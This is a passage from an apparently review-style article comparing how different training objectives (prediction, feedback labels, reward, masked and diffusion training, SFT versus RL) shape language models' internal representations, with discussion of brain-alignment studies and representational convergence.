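$$\sqrt{0.710\times 0.762}=0.74$$

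The observed value is about a tenth of that, so switching from GPT-P's training to GPT-F's changed the geometry far more than switching seeds did.

Theory predicts such a gap, because GPT-F can discard the words that GPT-P needs for prediction, but the details fit less well. If GPT-F had reached full neural collapse, any two seeds that judged every item correctly would have identical RDMs. The correlation between seeds in layer 2 was 0.775, which suggests that the collapse was incomplete. The gap between GPT-P and GPT-F was also as wide in layer 1 as in layer 2, although a label constrains the lower layers less directly.

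Part of the gap may come from measuring hidden states at the final token. A GPT-style classifier normally classifies a sentence from its final token, so GPT-F's loss acts directly on the state that the researchers measured. GPT-P has little left to predict there, because the sentence is over. The two models' hidden states might look more alike in the middle of a phrase, where both need the gender of the last noun, GPT-P to predict the next adjective's ending and GPT-F to check it. GPT-PF's results would fit this explanation, because its second layer resembled GPT-F's more than GPT-P's, even though its training multiplied the prediction loss by at least two.

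Yang and colleagues also tested whether changes in the hidden states between checkpoints went with changes in performance. Items whose hidden states changed in different ways also tended to differ in how the model's output changed, and this association was stronger in GPT-F than in GPT-P. The final token could also explain why it was stronger, because GPT-F's output depends only on that token's hidden state, whereas the researchers scored GPT-P by averaging log-probabilities over the whole sentence.

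Comparing GPT-F with GPT-R would be the most informative test of the effect of reward, because they perform the same task with different losses. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a correlation between their RDMs, but the existing runs are enough to calculate one, since ten seeds of each model give 100 pairs across objectives. An average near 0.74 would mean that labels and reward had led to the same geometry. A fairly high value would not be surprising, because the two gradients are similar when there are only two possible answers.

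### Data, heads and tasks

GPT-P and GPT-F differ in their training data as well as their loss. Half of the comparison items were ungrammatical, and only GPT-F had trained on such items.

The researchers trained a control model, GPT-P(L), on prediction, using GPT-P's 144 items plus minimally corrected versions of the 144 ungrammatical ones. It reached 94% on generation and matched the learners' brain activity as broadly as GPT-P did, so the small size of GPT-P's training set doesn't explain GPT-P's brain results. But GPT-P(L) wasn't trained on ungrammatical items either, and the researchers don't report the correlation between its hidden states and GPT-F's, so the control doesn't explain the 0.081 correlation.

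A quick first check would be to recompute the RDM correlations on the grammatical items alone. A better experiment would add a final token, "right" or "wrong", to all 288 items and train two models with the same vocabulary head. One would be trained only on the loss at that last token, which is GPT-F's task with GPT-P's kind of head, and the other on the loss at every token. Because the data and the head would be identical, any difference beyond seed noise would come from having to predict the words.

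Nobody knows whether GPT-P and GPT-F learned the grammar equally well, because the researchers gave them different tests. Each ungrammatical item in the judgement test has a corrected version, so the researchers could adapt the test for GPT-P just by counting how often it gives the corrected version a higher probability.

### Comparison with 102 learners

The participants trained for seven days. On the first day they lay in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They heard each phrase or sentence while seeing the matching game token or move, judged whether it was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross.

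For a small sphere around each point in the brain, the researchers built an RDM from the activity patterns that the items evoked. They then modelled it as a weighted sum of the models' RDMs:

$$D_{\text{brain}}=b_P D_P+b_F D_F+b_{PF}D_{PF}+\text{controls}+\text{error}$$

Each coefficient estimates what one model adds beyond the others. The controls are RDMs for an untrained model, item length and experimental block.

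GPT-P explained the most unique variance, although the people were learning from feedback. It also aligned better than the other models with 8 of 12 brain networks. GPT-F's alignment was mostly in the classic language areas and the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and meaning. When the researchers replaced GPT-F and GPT-PF in the equation with GPT-R and GPT-PR, GPT-PR showed significant alignment, especially in its second layer, but GPT-R showed none.

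The equation puts GPT-F at a disadvantage. In layer 2, the RDMs of GPT-F and GPT-PF share about 29% of their variance (0.543 squared), while those of GPT-P and GPT-PF share about 7%. Neither model gets credit for what it shares with GPT-PF, so GPT-F has more to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-P also came out ahead when the researchers analysed ten seeds separately:

| | GPT-P | GPT-F | GPT-R |
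|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with significant alignment | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Alignment of the seed-averaged RDM | Both layers | Layer 1 only | Neither layer |

The brain maps from two GPT-P runs correlated at about 0.86, while those from two GPT-F runs correlated at only 0.11 in layer 1 and 0.13 in layer 2. In the main analysis, GPT-F aligned with the brain more strongly in layer 2 than in layer 1, but the seed-averaged result was the reverse. Where GPT-F matches the brain therefore seems to depend largely on the run.

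GPT-F's hidden states were very consistent across seeds, but its brain maps weren't. One possible reason is that the consistent part of its geometry is the split between right and wrong, which a beginner's brain may hardly represent. The scans come from the first day, and even a week later the learners misjudged about a fifth of the items. Any match with the brain would then depend on minor features of the geometry that vary from seed to seed.

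GPT-P has to represent the words, and in this task the words determined what the participants heard and saw. Sentences about the same token and move sounded alike and came with similar pictures. GPT-P's advantage might therefore reflect the content of the sentences rather than prediction by the learners. Including the untrained model in the equation removes some of this effect, but only to the extent that random weights preserve word identity.

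The seed counts are also weak evidence that labels and reward produce different representations. A two-sided Fisher exact test comparing 4 of 10 seeds with 0 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if labels and reward had the same effect.

The match with people's behaviour changed during training. The researchers built an RDM from the participants' judgements over the seven days and compared it with four checkpoints of each model. GPT-P's hidden states were closer to the human pattern at the first two checkpoints, and GPT-F's were closer at the last. The brain regions that matched the models also changed. Updates early in GPT-P's training resembled activity in sensory areas, and later updates resembled activity in language and association areas. GPT-F showed the same shift, but weaker and later. All the brain comparisons use scans from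 the first day, so they track changes in the models, not in the learners.

### Predicting who would learn best

GPT-F did better at predicting which learners would go on to judge new sentences correctly. For each participant, Yang and colleagues trained another small GPT to simultaneously predict the next token in Brocanto2, reproduce the participant's judgements from the first two days, and match the participant's first-day brain responses. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, reduced those responses from 271,633 values to 768, the size of a hidden state. One version used brain regions that aligned with GPT-P, and another used regions that aligned with GPT-F.

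The researchers then tested each personal model on items it was not trained on, and correlated its score with the participant's real score on the seventh day. With behaviour alone, the correlation was 0.27. Adding the GPT-F regions raised it to 0.43, which increased the explained variance between people from about 7% to 18%. Adding the GPT-P regions gave no significant improvement over behaviour alone (p = 0.17), and the difference between the GPT-F and GPT-P versions was only just significant (p = 0.047).

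The result held under several checks. The correlation was 0.35 when the GPT-F regions had as many voxels as the GPT-P regions, 0.34 after adjusting for nonverbal intelligence, and 0.36 when both versions used the same language network.

A simpler method didn't reproduce the advantage. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small, reached 0.26 with the GPT-P regions and 0.27 with the GPT-F regions. The researchers warn against comparing these values with the 0.43, because the regression predicted the scores of people it had not trained on. But its two values can fairly be compared with each other, and they are almost equal. The reported checks vary the brain regions and the statistics but not the GPT-F seed, which is a concern given how much GPT-F's brain maps vary between runs.

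All the personal models had the same training objectives, including next-token prediction, so the result is about which brain signals are informative about a learner. It doesn't show that good learners rely more on feedback, and it isn't evidence of how GPT-F's hidden states differ from GPT-P's.

### What brain alignment can reveal about two models

Even a reliable difference in brain alignment gives little information about how similar two models are. Let $a$ be the correlation between one model's RDM and a brain region's, and let $b$ be the same for a second model. The correlation $r$ between the two models can then take any value in the range

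$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; r\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If GPT-F's RDM correlated with a brain region's at 0.1 and GPT-R's at 0, the correlation between the two models' RDMs could be anything from −0.995 to 0.995. Different alignment scores therefore prove little more than that the two RDMs aren't identical. Correlating the models' RDMs directly is easier, gives a definite answer and avoids scanner noise.

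Brain alignment also doesn't reliably show what kind of model the brain resembles. *System identification of neural systems* tested this by replacing brain recordings with the activations of artificial networks whose design was known. Common methods, including linear regression and CKA, varied widely in how well they identified the right network, and their success depended heavily on the stimulus images.

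A good match with brain activity also doesn't imply that the model and the brain share an objective. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Antonello and Huth found that within a language model, the representations that best predicted future words were worse models of the brain than others. They argue that language models match brain activity because they capture many kinds of linguistic information, whatever purpose that information serves. On this view, GPT-P would match brain activity better than GPT-F because choosing among 79 possible tokens requires richer hidden states than choosing between two labels.

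Even direct signs of prediction in the brain are disputed. Some researchers have found that brain activity before a word begins contains information about that word. As Antonello (2026) explains in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, this could happen without prediction, because neighbouring words in natural language are statistically related.

### Effects of data and instruction tuning

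Several studies of larger models show that brain alignment can change a great deal while the objective stays the same. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), every model learned to fill in masked tokens. Models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, also found that training data strongly influenced the fit. Even their untrained models explained a significant part of the brain signal, because the brain responds similarly each time a word recurs. A model's test loss predicted its brain score poorly.

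Instruction tuning, a form of SFT on instructions paired with responses, also changes the data while keeping the loss essentially the same. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) compared 8 base models with 17 tuned versions. They used linear regression to predict fMRI responses from hidden states, and found that tuning improved the predictions by 6.2% on average. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction score rose from 0.220 to 0.229 after tuning on conversations. Tuning did not generally improve how well the models' word probabilities matched human reading times.

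They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA twice on the same examples, once with the instructions and once without. Brain alignment rose both times, but more with the instructions. Both runs used the same starting weights, loss and target responses, so the difference in prompt text was enough to change how well the hidden states matched the brain.

Other comparisons had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), models with alignment training resembled brain activity more than their pretrained versions did, an effect the paper describes as larger than that of model size. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that tuning improved the match to brain activity in two models that process video, when the base and tuned versions were given the same instruction. *A foundation model to predict and capture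 human cognition* describes Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Its hidden states predicted the brain activity of 94 people in a decision task better than the original Llama's did.

In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit using brain scans and eye movements from about 50 people reading science articles. Alignment rose with model size, from 774 million to 65 billion parameters, but base and tuned models of the same size aligned equally well. Aw and colleagues had also tested three of the tuned models, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

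The two groups' results may differ because they measured different things. Aw and colleagues used hidden states, while Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. In most of Gao and colleagues' model pairs, tuning hardly changed the attention weights on ordinary sentences. Two models with the same attention weights can still have different hidden states, because the weights control only where information comes from, not what the model does with it. The two groups also used different reading material. Nastase (2025) notes in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* that instruction tuning might still help with particular kinds of language task. In one of Gao and colleagues' follow-ups, people answered questions about an audiobook. Tuning lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.219 to 0.211 and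 raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.243 to 0.259.

The models Aw and colleagues tested included one, StableVicuna, that had gone through RLHF after instruction tuning. RLHF changed its loss, training outputs and data at the same time, so a change in its brain score would have at least three possible causes.

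## Other training objectives compared from scratch, and evidence that models converge

Yang and colleagues' models differed in data and output head as well as objective. In an earlier experiment on natural text, Voita and colleagues (2019) kept more of these factors fixed. They trained the same six-layer transformer on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same English sentences and starting weights each time.

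### One transformer, three objectives

A masked predictor sees a whole sentence with some tokens hidden and learns to recover them from the words on both sides. In this experiment, it had to predict 15% of the tokens. The researchers replaced most of these with a mask symbol and some with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. They measured only the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

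At the same layer, models with different objectives were much further apart in PWCCA distance than models with different seeds. PWCCA tends to exaggerate seed differences, which makes this result more convincing. The masked predictor and the translation encoder were closer to each other than either was to the next-token predictor.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the masked predictor and the translation encoder have similar representations because both see the whole sentence and both have to represent the current word. In "the cat sat", the hidden state at "cat" helps a masked predictor output "cat" and helps a translation model produce "Katze". A next-token predictor has to use that hidden state to predict "sat".

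The same difference explains what happened to information about the current token on the way up through the layers:

| Objective | Information about the current token |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Falls steadily |
| Masked prediction | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | Falls much less |

To estimate this information, the researchers sorted the hidden states of the 1,000 most common tokens into 10,000 clusters and measured how much information a hidden state's cluster gave about its token. Such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, so the researchers also checked whether a word's nearest neighbours were other occurrences of the same word or of similar words, such as "was" and "were" for "is", and found nearly the same pattern.

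The masked predictor can recover lost information because a token's hidden state can regain it from the other tokens. In the next-token predictor, information about the previous word also faded towards the top layers, while information about the next word grew.

One difference between the models came from whether their training input was corrupted. Rare words had an extreme influence on other words' hidden states in the next-token and translation models, but not in the lower layers of the masked predictor. When Voita and colleagues retrained the next-token and translation models with 10% of their input words replaced at random, this influence disappeared. Other differences could also come from how the models were set up and trained, because their attention patterns differed, and the masked predictor trained for a million steps while the others stopped at convergence.

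### Masked and causal training at larger scale

Next-token prediction is also called causal training, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Recent studies have compared it with masked training in much larger models, but mostly by task scores. *Layer by Layer* (2025) notes that little work had directly compared the hidden layers of the two kinds of model, and finds that transformers trained on next-token prediction are especially likely to compress information in their middle layers.

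In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, all on the same sequence of texts. After fine-tuning, masked models were generally better at classifying sentences and answering questions. Causal models labelled individual words as well as masked models did, and clearly better at one model size.

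The word-labelling result complicates Voita and colleagues' proposal that next-token predictors are a worse starting point for other tasks because their top layers lose information about the current word. Either fine-tuning recovers that information from lower layers, or enough of it survives at the top. The causal models were also at a disadvantage because fine-tuning used attention in both directions, which they had never used before.

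Two studies seem to disagree about whether a causal model can become a good masked one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that switching a causal model to masked training worked better than giving a masked model the same extra training. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that a causal model with 1 billion parameters, after switching to masked training, still did worse on a sentence-inference test than a 400-million-parameter model trained with masking throughout. The amount of retraining may explain the disagreement, since it was up to about half of the original training in the first study and about 2.5% in the second.

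Weller and colleagues released pairs of models that differ only in objective and attention pattern, with over 200 checkpoints each. Measuring hidden states across these pairs would repeat the 2019 experiment with better controls.

The attention pattern is harder to separate from the objective. A next-token predictor can't use bidirectional attention, because its input would include the token it has to predict, but a masked predictor can use causal attention. Adding a masked predictor with causal attention as a third condition would show how much of the difference comes from the attention pattern.

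*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) removes the one-token offset between the objectives by having the model predict each masked token from the position before it, as a next-token predictor does. This makes it possible to train a single set of weights on both objectives. Adding 6.25% masked training to causal training raised accuracy on a grammar test by 4.2 points with bidirectional attention, and the best scores with causal attention came from models trained on a mixture. The same weights can therefore serve both objectives, although they could still produce different hidden states under the two attention patterns.

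Theory doesn't predict a large gap in ability either. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds of the same order on the errors of causal and masked models when they learn a task from examples in the prompt. Such bounds barely constrain the models' hidden states.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model extends masked prediction to whole texts. It learns to predict the masked tokens in a text when anywhere from a few to nearly all of them are masked. It generates text by starting with a sequence of masks and replacing them with tokens over several steps.

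*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli et al., 2026) compares three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained on diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 was trained on next-token prediction, and Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained on diffusion. The paper measures the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states in consecutive layers, which shows how much a layer changes the direction of the hidden state.

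In LLaDA's first 13 layers, the similarity was above 0.95, so these layers changed little. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and Dream, although trained with diffusion, had a profile close to Qwen2.5's. LLaDA's pattern seems stable, since *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found similar curves on three kinds of arithmetic problem, before and after instruction tuning.

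Goel and colleagues then removed the layers that changed the hidden states least, never two in a row. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, averaged over two mathematics and two coding tests:

| Layers removed | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream-base | Dream-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

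Dream-base did better than Qwen2.5-Instruct at four layers, which the researchers take as a sign that diffusion training partly restructured the model. But Dream-Instruct did worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct at the same point, and that comparison is fairer because both models are instruction-tuned. LLaDA is clearly robust, but the cause is unclear because LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its data, tokeniser and number of layers, and it is the only model of its kind in the study.

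Dream's inherited profile doesn't mean that it computes everything as Qwen2.5 does. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated how much each internal connection contributes to a correct answer. They kept the 1,000 most important connections in each model and calculated the average layer at which the important computation took place. They also studied a second pair, LLaMA-2 and its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA. The overlaps they report work out as follows:

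| Task | Shared connections, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer | Shared connections, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name to continue a story | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

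Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training mostly preserves the old computation when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. Computation for the last two tasks moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs, which supports this conclusion.

The shared connections fit this pattern less well, since Dream kept more of them for filling a gap than for choosing a name. The conversion also changed the data and how the models produce answers, so the researchers attribute the differences to the whole conversion rather than to the loss alone. Continuing Qwen2.5's next-token training on the same data would show how many connections change without diffusion.

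### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These experiments mainly show differences between models trained on different objectives. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that such differences should shrink as models improve. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances.

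"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why models might converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further. The paper also shows that, in an idealised case, models that learn which things occur together would all arrive at the same table of similarities, whether they learned from images or text.

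Their main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is easy to compute. For each of $N$ inputs, find the $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $S_1(i)$ and $S_2(i)$, and take the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_1(i)\cap S_2(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues ran vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models on the matching captions, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours ($k=10$). Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or a large remaining difference.

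The language models in this test all used next-token prediction, while the vision models' objectives varied, so the experiment provides more evidence about objectives for images than for text. Huh and colleagues also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge. One example is a classifier that only has to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and a model trained on one kind of reward may be another.

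### Criticism and replies

The first objection is that the test set was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) scaled the test up to a million images and found that the link between overlap and language ability weakened. A photograph of a steam train may have only a few other trains as possible neighbours among 1,024 images, but among a million, the models have to agree on which of thousands of trains are most like it. An overlap of 1% at that scale would be a thousand times chance, but only one shared neighbour for every ten images. The paper describes overlap at this level as partial, coarse agreement.

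A second objection is that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated for this, the trend weakened in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. They also found that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local relationships between inputs rather than on a complete shared geometry.

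Six texts are enough to show how large the gap between these measures can be. Suppose two models place them on a line, in three close pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 100, 101 |
| Second model | 0, 1 | 100, 101 | 10, 11 |

Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 1. Linear CKA is only 0.11, and RSA with Euclidean distances is −0.09, because the pairs that are close to each other differ between the models.

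*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in both scale and what they compare. Neighbour overlap is local and compares which items are neighbours, while CKA is global and compares how similar items are. The paper's answer, given in its title, is "Structure over Geometry". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) supports this by reporting that when neighbours count only if their distances also match, the trend with model size weakens as the required match becomes stricter.

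Other critics accept the measured alignment but dispute its interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old problem from the philosophy of mind, that correlations alone can't determine what an internal state represents. If a state occurs both for cows and for horses seen in the dark, it might represent "cow" or "cow or horse in the dark", so two models can share it without sharing a concept of cows. These objections matter less for comparing training objectives, which requires only that the measured similarities be real.

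### Geometry set by the statistics of a language

If models do converge, the training data may be the reason. Picozzi (2026) tested this in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, using eight pairs of synthetic languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and average uncertainty about the next token, but different probabilities for the next token given the context. Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on each language, at two sizes, and compared models matched for accuracy.

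The geometry depended on the language. Switching languages reproduced more than 99% of the squared separation built into the design, while switching architectures had almost no effect on the geometry.

However, this is a geometry of outputs. It uses the Fisher–Rao distance between next-token distributions, which can be written as

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_v\sqrt{p_v\,q_v}$$

Two contexts with the same next-token distribution are 0 apart, and two with no possible next token in common are 3.14 apart. If "cat" follows one context 90% of the time and "dog" 10%, and the other context has the reverse, the distance is 1.85. Any model that predicts the next token accurately in both contexts must reproduce that distance, whatever its hidden states. The experiment therefore confirms that accurate models share this geometry, but it doesn't establish that a language determines a model's hidden states. Picozzi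 also proves the shared geometry under stated conditions.

Picozzi compared ten released models with different architectures and found that their hidden states agreed less than their outputs. The average rank correlation between distance tables was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for last layers.

All the models in the synthetic-language test learned to predict the next token. Training on reward doesn't push a model to reproduce the probabilities of its training text, since the model can get a higher reward by always giving the best answer. Even the shared output geometry could therefore change with the objective.

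### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) argues that a network can produce good outputs even when its internal organisation is poor. It compares tiny networks that each draw one picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the program bred new networks from their choices. Others had the same architecture but learned by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

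The two networks produced nearly the same image of a skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the other network distorted several parts of the image at once. The researchers call the second network's organisation fractured, because it represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled, because it mixes unrelated parts. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits their ability to generalise and keep learning.

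The experiment shows that how a network arrives at an output can affect its internal representations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in its search method, its changing goals and its many intermediate pictures. Training a network by gradient descent on the same sequence of pictures would show whether the intermediate pictures matter more than the search method.

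The argument for extending this claim to large models is weaker. A network trained to reproduce one picture never has to generalise, so its training doesn't favour representing symmetry once instead of twice. A language model is trained on millions of texts that share the same regularities, and Huh and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to encourage shared representations. Inspecting single neurons and weights can also make a network look more entangled than it is, because a clean feature may be represented by a combination of neurons. Studies of large models would need to examine such combinations.

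### How models can converge and still differ

Networks can be fractured and still have converging representations, because the two hypotheses concern different levels of detail. A network can represent symmetry in two places and still put similar inputs close together. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a related case, in which 14 language models had similar encodings of whether an answer was correct, but removing that shared information changed only 1.5% of answers in the first test and an average of 5.5% in a broader one. Interventions on attention heads also revealed large differences between model families that CKA had not detected.

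The breadth of the training task also matters for convergence. Convergence among models that all predict varied natural text gives little reason to expect a classifier trained on one distinction to learn similar representations.

It is harder to tell whether models with different objectives converge as they get larger, because most experiments on objectives compare models at only one size. Similarity across objectives also needs to be compared with similarity between seeds of the same objective, since both can rise with scale. Suppose two small models with different objectives have a similarity of 0.3, while two seeds of the same objective reach 0.6. In larger models, the scores rise to 0.45 and 0.9. The models have become more alike, but similarity across objectives is still only half of what it is between seeds. Training several seeds per objective at each of several sizes would show whether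 that ratio rises towards 1.

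## Supervised and reinforcement training from the same starting model

Most reinforcement learning (RL) on language models starts from a model that can already write, so developers mainly need to know how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL each change the same base model. The two methods usually differ in the answers they train on as well as in the loss.

### The same maths problems, taught in two ways

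In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with the larger Qwen3-32B and kept those with correct final answers. They made one set with Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode on, which produces long traces of trial and checking, and another with it off. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer and no KL penalty.

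They tested the models on maths and on four kinds of task that need little reasoning: answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting false statements, and applying common sense about time. The table gives average scores and a measure of how far the hidden states moved.

| Model | Maths score | Non-reasoning score | PCA shift, maths | PCA shift, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
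| Base | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| SFT with thinking traces | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| SFT without thinking traces | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| RL | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

SFT with thinking traces came close to RL on maths but scored less than half as high as the base model on the other tasks. RL scored higher than the base model on both.

Some of that loss may come from new writing habits rather than lost ability. The SFT model with thinking traces scored 2.3% on the test of spotting false statements. Guessing would score far higher on a two-way choice, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. When asked for a resignation email, an SFT model filled its response with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

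The learning rate was also fifty times higher for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$) than for RL ($1\times10^{-6}$), which alone could move the SFT models further from the starting model.

### What PCA shift measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In each layer $i$, Huan and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the top two directions and averaged the results over the inputs, before and after training. If $\Delta m_{i,1}$ and $\Delta m_{i,2}$ are the changes in those two averages, the PCA shift over $L$ layers works out as

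$$d=\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(\Delta m_{i,1},\,\Delta m_{i,2}\big)\Big\|$$

The researchers conclude that RL keeps the model's internal geometry stable and that this stability protects its general abilities. Their maths results fit the claim about stability, since RL's shift was less than half of either SFT model's. However, the non-reasoning results don't fit the claim that stability protects general abilities. RL and SFT with thinking traces had almost the same shift (36.9 and 38.2), but RL scored 53.2 and SFT with thinking traces scored 21.1. SFT without thinking traces shifted the model three times as far as SFT with them, but did less damage.

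In the survey of released models, a larger shift also did not always mean worse performance. S1.1-32B, an SFT model, got worse at the non-reasoning tasks with a shift of only 7.5, while General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, an RL model, improved with a shift of 64.8.

The formula suggests several reasons for this. PCA shift tracks only the average hidden state, so it would miss even a complete rearrangement of the texts' hidden states if their average stayed the same. CKA would miss a change in the average alone, because centring removes the average. PCA shift also measures movement in only two directions per layer. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this two-direction limit by measuring the distance between average hidden states in the full space and using PCA only for plots.

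Averaging over layers can also make shifts cancel out. A principal direction and its opposite describe the data equally well, so the sign of each projection is arbitrary. Suppose two layers each shift by 10 along their first principal direction. The average is 10, but if the software flips the sign in one layer, the average is 0.

Finally, the measure isn't divided by the size of the hidden states. The shifts on non-reasoning tasks ranged from 0.0 for a Llama model to 5,486 for one based on Qwen2.5. Some Qwen2.5 models have single activations in the thousands, so a change in one of them could produce a huge shift even if most of the hidden state stayed the same.

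SFT and RL differed more clearly in how much they changed the model's outputs. On a set of instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 for SFT without thinking traces and 0.019 for RL.

### Three ways to compare weight updates

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT and RL models on different answers, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each of six losses on the same answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the answers, four for each of about 40,000 maths problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong.

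The researchers used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W'=W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The update $\Delta W$ contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so the researchers compared the updates.

The simplest comparison treats each update as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between two lists:

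$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\frac{\langle \Delta W_1,\Delta W_2\rangle}{\|\Delta W_1\|\,\|\Delta W_2\|}$$

A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. At a cosine of 0, the updates are orthogonal, so neither has a component in the other's direction.

Principal angles compare the sets of directions that two updates write into. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions in the two sets that are perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, a floor and a wall share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are orthonormal bases for the two sets, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$.

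Mode connectivity tests whether a difference in weights matters to performance. The researcher mixes the two updates as $(1-t)\Delta W_1+t\,\Delta W_2$ and measures the loss as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss has no hump (called a barrier) in between, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions.

### One set of answers, several losses

The table compares each update with the update from SFT on all the answers, right and wrong. The last row comes from a separate run in which the model trained on its own answers.

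| Loss | Use of the answers | Cosine with SFT | Median smallest principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correct answers only | 0.977 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | All answers, weighted by reward | 0.967 | 8.2° |
| DFT | Each token weighted by the model's own probability for it | 0.572 | 26.7° |
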